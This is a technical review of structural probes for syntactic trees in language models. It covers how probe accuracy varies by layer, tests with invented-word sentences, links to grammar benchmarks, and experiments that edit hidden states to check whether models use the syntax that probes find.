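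These scores are well below the 82.3% that Limisiewicz and Mareček's standard linear probe reached with BERT-large on the English Web Treebank. One likely reason is that a word's vector in BERT can include information from the words after it. The two studies may also have trained and scored their probes differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from BERT's access to later words.

Researchers can also use layer curves to compare versions of one model. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* added syntactic structure to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, then probed every layer using 3,000 trees from the Penn Treebank. UUAS rose mainly in the lower and upper layers, where ordinary models tend to score worst.

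### What a rise or a fall can mean

Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so by the data-processing inequality, the hidden states of a whole sentence can't hold more information about its tree at layer 7 than at layer 1. A rising curve means the layers have moved information between words or rearranged it into a form that B can use.

A falling curve is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have discarded part of the tree or may keep it in a form that this probe can't read. For instance, a late layer might add information about the next word along the same directions that carry the tree, and a linear probe would then have trouble separating the two.

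Some evidence suggests that information about one piece of syntax remains in the final layers. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained linear classifiers on hidden states to identify who is to leave in sentences like "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). Accuracy stayed high through the final layers in their three main Qwen3 models.

Lu and colleagues also read the answer from earlier layers using the model's own output map, which normally turns the last hidden state into scores for the next word. In instruction-tuned models, the layer they identified this way was about ten layers later than the one they identified with the classifier. So even for the same fact in the same model, the layer identified depends on the method used.

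The evidence is limited to 48 test items, and the researchers describe the comparison of layers as preliminary. Choosing between two people is also much easier than recovering a whole tree, so the tree could still become harder to recover in layers where this choice remains readable.

A non-linear probe could help explain the fall. Suppose a researcher ran a linear and a non-linear probe on every layer, with the same training objective:

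- If the linear curve fell near the output and the non-linear one stayed level, the tree would still be there in a bent form.
- If the gap between them were the same at every layer, the non-linear probe would have a general advantage that has nothing to do with the fall.
- If both fell together, the tree might be gone, or it might be in a form that neither probe can read.

The 2021 RBF kernel can't answer this question, because it gives the same trees as a linear probe with the same matrix. If the gap between their scores grew in the later layers, that would only show that a good linear matrix exists there and has become harder to find by ordinary training. The test needs a probe that can reorder distances, such as the Poincaré probe or Pal and Pawar's version of the RBF probe. The only result so far is Pal and Pawar's very small gain at the last layer of BERT-large, which looks more like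 the linear and non-linear scores falling together.

### Mixing layers

A tree could be spread over several layers, in which case separate probes would each find only part of it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave their classifier a weighted average of all the layers:

h_i = γ Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

Here h_i^(ℓ) is the hidden state of word i at layer ℓ, the weights s_ℓ add up to 1, and γ rescales the result. Training fits the weights and the classifier together. The centre of gravity, Σ ℓ·s_ℓ, is the average layer that the classifier uses.

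In their tasks, the classifier predicts labels and does not have to find the tree. For dependencies, it receives the vectors of two words that the treebank links, such as "Cats" and "sleep", and has to name the relation (here, subject).

Tenney and colleagues also wanted to know by which layer BERT has worked out the answer, so they trained a series of classifiers. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, the expected layer is:

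E = Σ_ℓ ℓ·Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ

The sums start at layer 1, so cases that the classifier gets right from the word alone do not count.

By both measures, the tasks followed the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was the same in BERT-base and BERT-large.

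The two measures give different results, however. For many tasks in BERT-large, the score improves most in layers 1–7, while the mixing weights concentrate in layers 9–20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to the number of easy cases. Shallow cues are enough to label most links in the early layers, so the score rises only slightly when later layers resolve the few difficult ones. The highest weights tend to be on or just after the last layers that still improve the score. A researcher using the same model and data could therefore report that BERT's syntax is in the low layers or the middle ones, depending on the measure.

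*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) points out that training data alone determines the weights, so they don't indicate which layers matter on new sentences. A weight is also not quite a share of the information, since a layer with longer vectors contributes more to the average at the same weight. The same paper reports that the weights form smooth curves over the layers, which suggests that BERT adds and removes information gradually.

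The pipeline is an average over many sentences, and single sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the classifier initially favours the city as the meaning of "Toronto" when applied to BERT-base's early layers. It switches to the sports team once later layers have identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". Here the model resolves the word's role in the sentence before the simpler question of what type of name it is.

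### Which part of the tree comes first?

*Derivational Probing* (2025) combines this method with the structural probe to trace how the tree forms. For each layer ℓ, the researchers mix the hidden states of layers 0 to ℓ, train a matrix B_ℓ on the mixture, and take the minimum spanning tree. They then divide the edges into two kinds. In "The film received positive reviews from critics":

- The macro-structure joins the main verb to its direct dependents: received–film, received–reviews and received–from.
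- The micro-structures are the phrases below it: The–film, positive–reviews and from–critics.

(The trees follow the older convention, in which the preposition heads its phrase.) The researchers calculate UUAS separately for each structure, and then its expected layer. Take a model with four layers and these invented scores:

| Layers in the mixture | Micro-structure UUAS | Macro-structure UUAS |
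|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 |
| 0–1 | 80 | 40 |
| 0–2 | 90 | 60 |
| 0–3 | 90 | 75 |
| 0–4 | 90 | 80 |

The micro-structure gains 30 points at layer 1 and 10 at layer 2, so its expected layer is (30 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 40 = 1.25. The macro-structure gains 10, 20, 15 and 5 points at layers 1 to 4, so its expected layer is 2.3. This model would build its trees from the bottom up, with phrases first and the clause afterwards. If the macro-structure had the lower expected layer, the model would work from the top down, and if the two values were equal, it would build both in parallel.

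The researchers used 50,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 40,000 of them for training. They kept only single-clause sentences whose main verb had few kinds of dependents. The trees came from an automatic parser, spaCy, rather than human annotators, so the probe was trained to match spaCy's output.

In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the macro-structure had the highest expected layer in all four sentence types the researchers tested, which fits a bottom-up order. Overall UUAS levelled off around the middle layers and did not fall afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the layer mixture, since the probe can keep using the middle layers when later ones are added. Their method therefore shows by which layer a structure has become readable, but not whether it remains readable in later layers.

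Edge length is another possible explanation for the order. Most micro edges join adjacent or nearly adjacent words, while the link from a verb to its subject or object often crosses a phrase. BERT may resolve short links before long ones, wherever they are in the tree. Comparing micro and macro edges of the same length would help separate the effect of length from that of position in the tree.

In the small and medium versions of GPT-2, by contrast, the expected layers for the two kinds of structure were close together, so GPT-2 seems to build both in parallel. The researchers caution that their method treats the sentence as a whole, whereas GPT-2 also builds structure word by word.

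### Does the timing affect grammar?

The same researchers then looked for a link to behaviour, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". To score a sentence, they hid each word in turn, took the probability BERT gave the hidden word, and combined these probabilities. The grammatical sentence scored better in 984 pairs with BERT-base and 983 with BERT-large.

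The macro-structure formed earlier in failures than in successes in BERT-base, but later in BERT-large. In the plotted examples, the subject and verb came together around layer 5 in a successful sentence, but only around layer 12 in a BERT-large failure. The researchers suggest that the clause is best connected within a certain range of layers, and that connecting it earlier or later causes errors.

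This is weak evidence because it rests on 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other. Each sentence has two main macro edges, so a single edge changes the UUAS of the failures by about three points. The error bars show variation between five training runs of the probe, not between sentences. An account that allows errors in both directions would also fit almost any difference between the groups.

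The two illustrated failures are also puzzling. Both have two plural nouns before the verb, as in "The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes". Linking the verb to the wrong noun would still favour "avoid", so that mistake can't by itself explain why BERT preferred "avoids".

A link between syntax probe results and grammatical performance within one model may not hold between models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compared 32 models and found that probe results did not predict performance on grammar tests.

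### Finite and infinitival clauses in 13 models

Layer-by-layer probing can also test a particular construction. Chen and Chin wrote 1,000 sets of three questions along these lines:

- Bare: "What did they watch her open?"
- Infinitival: "What did they expect her to open?"
- Finite: "What did they think she opened?"

In the UD tree, the lower subject ("her" or "she") is one edge from the lower verb in all three questions. If the probe's distance between them depended only on the tree it was trained to match, it would also be the same in all three. This distance was measured at every layer with probes already trained on the English Web Treebank, and the other two questions were compared with the bare one.

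The finite clause brought subject and verb closer together, and the infinitival clause moved them apart. Each effect was statistically significant at more than half the layers of every model, with a typical size of 0.1 to 0.3 on a squared distance of 2 to 3. These are the layer counts for five of the 13:

| Model | Finite closer than bare | Infinitival further than bare |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 17 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
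| Gemma-3-27B | 52 of 62 | 52 of 62 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

Chen and Chin count layers because picking the best one can mislead. They also measured the distance from "what" to the lower subject. The finite and infinitival effects on this distance peaked at different layers in all 13 models, so a paper that reported each effect at its peak would compare different layers without making that obvious.

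Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so finding an effect in 17 layers provides far fewer than 17 independent confirmations. The two columns also count each effect separately, so in Gemma-3-1B both effects might occur together at as few as nine of the 26 layers.

In the infinitival question, "to" comes between the subject and the verb, which could explain the longer distance there. It can't explain why the finite distance is shorter than the bare one, since the subject and verb are adjacent in both. Chen and Chin base their explanation on Chomsky's theory of phases, which are parts of a sentence that the grammar completes as units. A finite clause is a phase that contains both subject and verb. In the infinitival clause, the edge of a smaller phase separates them, and no lower phase contains both. If words in the same phase have more similar hidden states, the subject and verb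 should be closer in the finite clause.

But the finite clause also contains that smaller phase. Chen and Chin have to assume that sharing the large phase pulls the words together more than the small phase separates them, and the theory of phases doesn't give the size of either effect. They also note a simpler possibility, that only the finite clause has a tensed verb agreeing with its subject.

A control test used "expect" in both questions (as in "What did they expect she opened?") to check whether the main verb's meaning caused the difference. The infinitival distance was still larger than the finite one at most layers in all 13 models, but in four of them the typical finite distance was no longer below the bare one. In those four, the extra "to" could also explain the remaining difference.

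In their strongest test, they kept the words of an infinitival question but replaced the main verb's hidden state, in an early layer, with that of a verb like "think" from a finite question. In later layers, this should move the lower subject and verb closer together, and "what" and the lower subject further apart. Putting an infinitival verb into a finite question should do the opposite. All four changes went the predicted way in eight of the 13 models, and in three more, one direction of the swap produced both predicted changes. Swapping verbs of the same kind had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

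The effect of the swap was concentrated around the layers where the original difference was largest. Because "to" and agreement stay the same when only the hidden state changes, it is hard to attribute the changes to either of them. Five models still don't fully fit, and Chen and Chin have no general explanation for them.

### The annotation scheme changes the curve

All these curves depend on which tree the probe is trained to find. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* compares two schemes in 13 languages, using multilingual BERT and a set of ELMo models. UD links content words directly, while Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) treats prepositions and auxiliaries as heads.

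In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", the UD root is "chased", "room" depends on it, and the last "the" depends on "room", two edges below the root. In SUD, the path from the root to the same "the" is has–chased–from–room–the, which has four edges. Longer paths like this usually make SUD trees taller than UD trees.

The researchers combined the distance and depth probes and scored directed trees. In multilingual BERT, layers 7 and 8 did best across languages. These layers are higher than the researchers expected from Tenney and colleagues' results. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since naming a given link is easier than finding the whole tree. A weighted average of all the layers usually did better than any single layer.

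Averaged over the languages, UD trees scored higher than SUD trees from layer 3 onwards, and the gap peaked at 3 points in layer 7. In Italian and Japanese, the gap was over 10 points around the best layers. Ordinary parsers trained on the two schemes did almost equally well (89.9% for UD and 89.6% for SUD), so SUD trees aren't simply harder to learn. UD's advantage was greatest in languages where SUD makes the trees much taller (correlation 0.82).

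Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish showed the opposite pattern, with higher scores for SUD than for UD. The gap was widest in the first four layers and the last two, and it shrank or nearly vanished at layers 7 and 8. So in these languages the UD score must fall more steeply towards the output than the SUD score does. Part of the late decline therefore depends on which annotation scheme the researcher uses.

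### What a final-layer test leaves open

White and colleagues compared their kernels only on the final layer of multilingual BERT and only with UD trees. Their linear baseline therefore comes from a layer well past the best one. For Basque, Finnish and Turkish, three of their six languages, it also uses an annotation scheme that suits that layer less well than the alternative. They acknowledge using only one scheme, but expect their main finding to hold for others because they attribute it to how attention works.

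The RBF probe's lead of 4.8 points in English could be larger, smaller or absent at layer 7. If the lead were largest at the end of the network, the kernel would mainly help where the linear probe does poorly. A constant lead across layers would fit the paper's argument that skip connections keep the space in roughly the same shape from layer to layer.

A researcher could check that argument by training B on layer 7 and using it unchanged on layer 12. If the two layers arrange their words in the same way, B should produce nearly the same trees on layer 12 as on layer 7. If B fails but a matrix newly trained on layer 12 does well, the tree lies along different directions in the later layers, though a linear probe can still recover it.

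## Does a high score mean the probe found syntax that the model uses?

A structural probe can score well without having found syntax that the model uses. It may be reading cues that usually accompany syntax, such as what the words mean or how close together they are. Or it may find real syntax in the hidden states that the model doesn't use to make predictions. Researchers check whether a probe relies on cues by testing it on unusual sentences. To find out what the model uses, they compare probe results with the model's behaviour or edit the model's hidden states.

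### Sentences made of invented words

A probe trained on ordinary text can learn to choose between possible trees using what the words mean, as readers do. In both "She ate pasta with a fork" and "She ate pasta with cheese", grammar allows the "with" phrase to attach to either "ate" or "pasta". Readers rely on meaning to attach "with a fork" to "ate" and "with cheese" to "pasta".

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell removed clues from word meaning by replacing regular nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the English Web Treebank's test sentences with invented words that had matching grammatical endings. They kept words like "the" and "with" and left the gold trees unchanged. They call the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem.

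They trained the perceptron probe and the structural probe on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained BERT). Their baselines included context-free word vectors, a left-to-right chain that links each word to the next, and a "majority tree" for each sentence length, which links the positions most often linked in the training data.

Every probe did worse on the invented words. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but the probe still beat all the baselines. With BERT, it was 20.4 points ahead of fixed word vectors combined with position. The structural probe kept much less of its lead. Its advantage over the majority tree shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 DSpr with BERT and from 0.074 to 0.017 with RoBERTa. With GPT-2, it scored 0.580, just below the chain's 0.584.

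Even a perfect parser would show some of this drop. In "She blicked the dorf with a snerp", nobody can tell whether "with a snerp" modifies "blicked" or "the dorf", but the gold tree contains only one of these attachments. Readers also can't tell from an invented verb whether it takes an object, which is arguably a fact about syntax rather than meaning.

Tokenisation may have made the drop larger. Models tend to split an unfamiliar word into several tokens, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first token's vector. In GPT-2, a token can't attend to later ones, so this vector can't contain information about the word's ending, which is often the best clue to its part of speech. The first token's vector can contain that information in BERT and RoBERTa, which may help explain why only GPT-2 fell below the chain.

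Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusions about the models. They say that the probes may be at fault, and that a fair test would also train the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few invented words to do this. They add that undirected trees are easy to guess. Five words can form only 125 undirected trees, but over a billion trees when every edge has a direction and a label.

A more flexible probe may be better at using non-syntactic cues as well as at finding syntax. A small neural network could learn many separate facts about which words go together, while a linear probe has to fit them all into one set of distances. The 2021 RBF kernel can't use any cue that a linear probe can't, but training could still produce a matrix that relies more on word meaning.

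Nobody seems to have reported how an RBF probe does on Jabberwocky sentences, though the test would be easy to run. White and colleagues' RBF probe scored 4.8 points higher than their linear one in English. If that gap remained with invented words, word meaning would be unlikely to explain it.

### Distance, depth and the wrong noun

Probes also make mistakes with ordinary words. To find out when, Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and Polar Probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. They tested the probes on held-out treebank sentences and on 80,000 sentences they generated from templates, checking whether each gold link was in the probe's spanning tree.

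On the treebank, the probe's accuracy fell as word distance and tree depth increased. These factors overlap, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the probe would find a link, using all of them at once. Distance and depth were again the best predictors.

The generated sentences vary one factor at a time. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates the subject from its verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because it also learns the labels of the links.

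The researchers varied depth alone by nesting clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The innermost subject and verb ("fox protects") are adjacent at every depth. Accuracy on this link fell with each level of nesting, and raw distances between hidden states did as well as the trained probes. Within a single nested sentence, though, the probes recovered the inner links better than the outer ones. The inner links are deeper but shorter, so distance seems to matter more than depth.

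Word predictability hardly affected the probes' accuracy. It was measured by surprisal, −log p(w), which is high when the model gave word w a low probability. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should therefore cope better with nonsensical sentences than with long or deep links. The Jabberwocky results limit how far this suggestion applies. An invented word lacks the familiar part of speech and, if it is a verb, the familiar pattern of objects that an unexpected real word still has.

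In sentences like "Cats near dogs sleep", the probe tends to connect "sleep" to both nouns. A tree can't contain a loop, so this rules out the correct link between "Cats" and "dogs". The researchers found that this error also tends to make the probe miss the link between "near" and "dogs". When it does, only Cats–sleep is correct, which gives a UUAS of 33%, the same as the left-to-right chain. The problem is milder in BERT-large, where attention runs in both directions.

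Even here, distance doesn't fully explain the probe's results. The probe did better when the two nouns differed in number, as in "Cats near the dog sleep", where only "Cats" agrees with the verb. It did worse when the researchers changed the verb so that it no longer agreed with its subject. The nouns and the verb are in the same order in all these sentences, so a probe that used only position would show neither effect. People also make more errors when the verb is ungrammatical, but they seldom misread such a short sentence, and the researchers call the resemblance superficial.

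Despite these errors, the trained probes were much more accurate overall than either raw distances between hidden states or a baseline that links words by their closeness in the sentence.

Vigneaux and colleagues confirmed the effect of distance in five models, with accuracy dropping steeply over the first few words and then levelling off. Accuracy falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the distance for some relations, such as negation, but not for others, such as clauses that act as objects ("I think he needs cookies"). Accuracy is also lower for relations whose heads are more varied words.

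The relations that probes recover best mostly involve a small set of words in fixed phrases, such as "there" in "there is", so a probe could find many of them by recognising the words. But familiar words alone don't produce the overall pattern. When Vigneaux and colleagues repeated their analysis on a RoBERTa model trained on sentences whose words had been shuffled, they couldn't reproduce any of the results.

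### What could cause the errors?

Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest three possible causes: training data skewed towards neighbouring words, a curved encoding, and errors in the model itself. If skewed training data is the cause, a probe trained on more long links should do better, and they recommend trying this. But the number of examples can't explain everything. Vigneaux and colleagues note that loosely joined clauses ("I learned my lesson: don't forget to set the timer") are about as common in their corpus as the "there" relation, but the probe recovers them far less often.

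The model's behaviour can help test whether a probe's error comes from the model. In *Derivational Probing*, BERT preferred the correct verb in over 98% of pairs, such as "avoid" over "avoids" after "The senators behind the brilliant architect". It must therefore have had some information about the subject's number. If a probe links the verb to "architect" in a sentence where the model chooses "avoid", the model is probably using information that the probe missed. That information could be encoded non-linearly, but it could also be a simple linear marker of the subject's number that is unrelated to tree distance.

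A higher overall UUAS for a non-linear probe wouldn't show whether it had found syntax that the model uses. If the training data favours links between neighbouring words, a more flexible probe may just learn that pattern better and score higher on the many short links. A gain on sentences with a misleading noun or a long gap, where favouring neighbours gives the wrong tree, would be better evidence. Both probes should also be trained on the same sentences.

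### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If models rely on the syntax that probes find, we might expect models with higher probe scores to do better on grammar tests. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters, using the structural, orthogonal and head-word probes, which are all linear. Before probing, the researchers subtracted each word's starting vector from its hidden states to limit how much the probes could rely on word meaning.

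The grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The researchers ran the probes on the grammatical sentences and used regression to test whether probe scores predicted the pass rate.

Models with higher structural probe scores did not do significantly better on BLiMP. A model with 10 points more UUAS scored only about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP, and probe scores explained about 5% of the variation between models. For the head-word probe, the estimated effect was zero.

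Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, since a model with better hidden states in general might do well on both tests. The researchers therefore trained a control probe that does not measure syntax. It predicts the distance between two words' vectors in GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, and compares only words with the same part of speech.

BLiMP covers 13 grammatical phenomena, and the structural and orthogonal probes each predicted the pass rate on only one of them, agreement between a pronoun like "herself" and the noun it refers to. But the control probe predicted the pass rate on irregular word forms about as well. Since that probe learned nothing about sentence structure, a single correlation of this size is weak evidence that the syntax encoded in a model explains how well it does on grammar tests.

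A whole-tree score includes many links that are irrelevant to a given test. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", choosing "aggravate" over "aggravates" depends on the link between "prints" and the verb. The researchers checked whether the probe found the one link that mattered in four difficult sets of sentence pairs. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, in about 40–60% of cases.

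The rate of disagreement depends partly on how often the model and the probe each succeed, so this rate need not mean that they agree only by chance. Suppose the model passes 90% of the pairs and the probe finds the link in 45% of the sentences. Even if the probe finds the link only in sentences that the model gets right, they disagree in 45% of cases. It would be more informative to report how much more often the model passes when the probe has found the link than when it has not.

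The researchers also compared whole-tree scores within each model. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models, out of 32, in which UUAS was significantly higher for passed pairs than for failed ones. Differences between models don't affect this comparison, but the scores again include all the links that don't affect the answer.

These results show that a linear probe's UUAS poorly predicts how well a model handles grammar. All 32 models could still use their trees while differing in how easily a linear probe can read them. If some models store syntax in a more curved form than others, a non-linear probe might predict BLiMP results better. Better prediction would support the non-linear probe more than a few extra points of UUAS would, provided that a control probe of the same kind did not show the same improvement.

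### Changing the tree inside the model

*What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) tested what the model uses by editing its hidden states. BERT-large was given sentences that had a missing word and could be parsed in two ways, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". Filling the blank with "was" means that only the dog is falling, while "were" means that the boy and the dog both are.

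The researchers stopped the model at one layer and changed the hidden states until the probe's output matched one of the two trees. They then ran the remaining layers and checked whether BERT's preference between singular and plural words shifted to match that tree. If only the probe's output changed, the probe was either reading information the model didn't use or doing the parsing itself.

The method is like training a probe in reverse. The probe's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes the hidden states:

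h ← h − η ∇_h L(p(h), t)

Here p(h) is the probe's output, t is the chosen tree, L is the probe's loss and η is the step size. For a linear distance probe, the gradient of the squared distance between words i and j with respect to h_i is:

∇ d_B(h_i, h_j)² = 2A(h_i − h_j), where A = BᵀB

In plain gradient descent, the edit therefore moves words together or apart only along directions that B reads, and leaves the rest of each hidden state alone. (The researchers used Adam, which rescales the step for each number separately, so their edits could stray from those directions.)

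They tested linear depth and distance probes, and distance probes that were two- or three-layer neural networks. They also ran the experiment on a BERT further trained to answer questions about a text. They asked it, for example, who had the telescope in "The girl saw the boy with the telescope".

| Probe used for the edit | BERT filling in a blank | BERT answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, linear | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |
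| Distance, linear | Moved predictions to fit the tree | No consistent effect |
| Distance, two or three layers | Moved them further | No consistent effect |

With the three-layer probe, editing towards the "were" tree made plural words significantly more likely at several layers, including 6 to 14. Editing had a similar effect in sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the blank can be an adverb such as "immediately" or the subject of "ran", such as "she".

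This is stronger evidence than a probe score because the words of the sentence never change. Each sentence also has two target trees, and the model's predictions moved in different directions for the two, which would be unlikely if the disturbance had merely damaged the hidden states. The linear distance probe also had the expected effect, so BERT seems to use at least some of the tree information that a linear probe can find.

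Chen and Chin found that replacing a verb's hidden state changed the probe's distances in later layers. This shows that the structure influences later hidden states, but they leave open whether the model's behaviour relies on it.

### When a hidden state holds the same information twice

The negative result for question answering turned out to be misleading. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, point out that a hidden state may hold two copies of the same syntactic information. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses the other, editing the probe's copy won't affect the model.

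To look for such copies, they split BERT-base's hidden states at layer 4 into two halves of 384 numbers each. They estimated that one half held 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) of information about a word's depth in the tree, the other held 2.6, and the two together held only 2.7. If the halves had held separate information, the total would have been about 4.8, so most of the information about depth in one half is also in the other.

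The study's solution was to train probes with dropout, which keeps a probe from relying on any one copy of the syntactic information. The probe has to learn to use all the copies, so an edit made with it changes all of them. All the study's probes were three-layer networks, some trained with dropout and some without.

Edits made with the dropout probes had much larger effects. Edits with the depth probe, which had little effect before, now changed BERT's predictions for missing words. The question-answering model changed its answers to fit the chosen tree. It also did better on 288 difficult questions when the researchers edited its hidden states towards the correct tree. One of these questions was about what was green in "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green".

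In two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit shifted the predictions by more than one percentage point. On the prompts designed for this test, both models always predicted that the second sentence followed from the first, so they may have relied on something other than syntax.

Dropout lowered the probes' usual parsing scores but made edits based on them more effective. A probe can build good trees from one copy of the information, but an edit has to change whichever copy the model uses. Ranking probes by UUAS may therefore give a different order from ranking them by how well they identify what the model relies on.

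Attention heads raise a similar problem. Some heads in GPT-2 consistently attend from a verb to its subject. Timkey (2026) notes in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* that such a head might duplicate information available elsewhere, or that its pattern might be a by-product of the model's syntactic processing.

### Are non-linear probes better guides to what the model uses?

In the 2021 experiment, edits made with non-linear distance probes changed BERT's predictions more than edits made with the linear one. Similarly, Eisape and colleagues found that only edits made with a neural-network probe had the expected effect in GPT-2. Tucker and colleagues conclude that the usual advice to prefer simple probes may be misleading.

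These results are better evidence for non-linear probes than a higher UUAS, because a probe that had only learned to parse would have no obvious way to move the model's predictions in the right direction. But they don't show that the model encodes syntax non-linearly. The larger probes may have read more of the redundant copies of the syntactic information, which a linear probe trained with dropout might also do. This remains untested because the 2022 study didn't include a linear probe.

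The size of the edits could also matter. In the 2021 experiment, each edit continued until the probe's loss stopped improving, so different probes may have changed the hidden states by different amounts. Training time matters too, as Tucker and colleagues found in the 2022 follow-up, where a distance probe trained for 30 passes through the data had less effect on the question-answering model than one trained for up to 100. A fair comparison would use edits of equal size and give both probes the same dropout and enough training.

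No one seems to have published an experiment of this kind with an RBF probe. For the 2021 kernel, the gradient shows what to expect. If r is the distance between the two words after multiplication by B, then the gradient of the RBF squared distance is:

∇ d² = (2/σ²) exp(−r²/2σ²) A(h_i − h_j)

For each pair of words, the RBF gradient points in the same direction as the linear gradient, but its size is different and is close to zero for words that are already far apart. With the same B, an RBF edit therefore gives the pairs different weights, but in plain gradient descent it can't move the hidden states in any direction that B maps to zero.

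A researcher could compare the matrices B learned by an RBF probe and a linear probe by using each with ordinary squared distance to make edits of the same size. If the RBF probe's matrix moved the model's predictions further towards the chosen tree, its higher UUAS would partly reflect a better match with the directions the model uses. If the two matrices worked equally well, we would learn little from the extra edges about how the model handles syntax.
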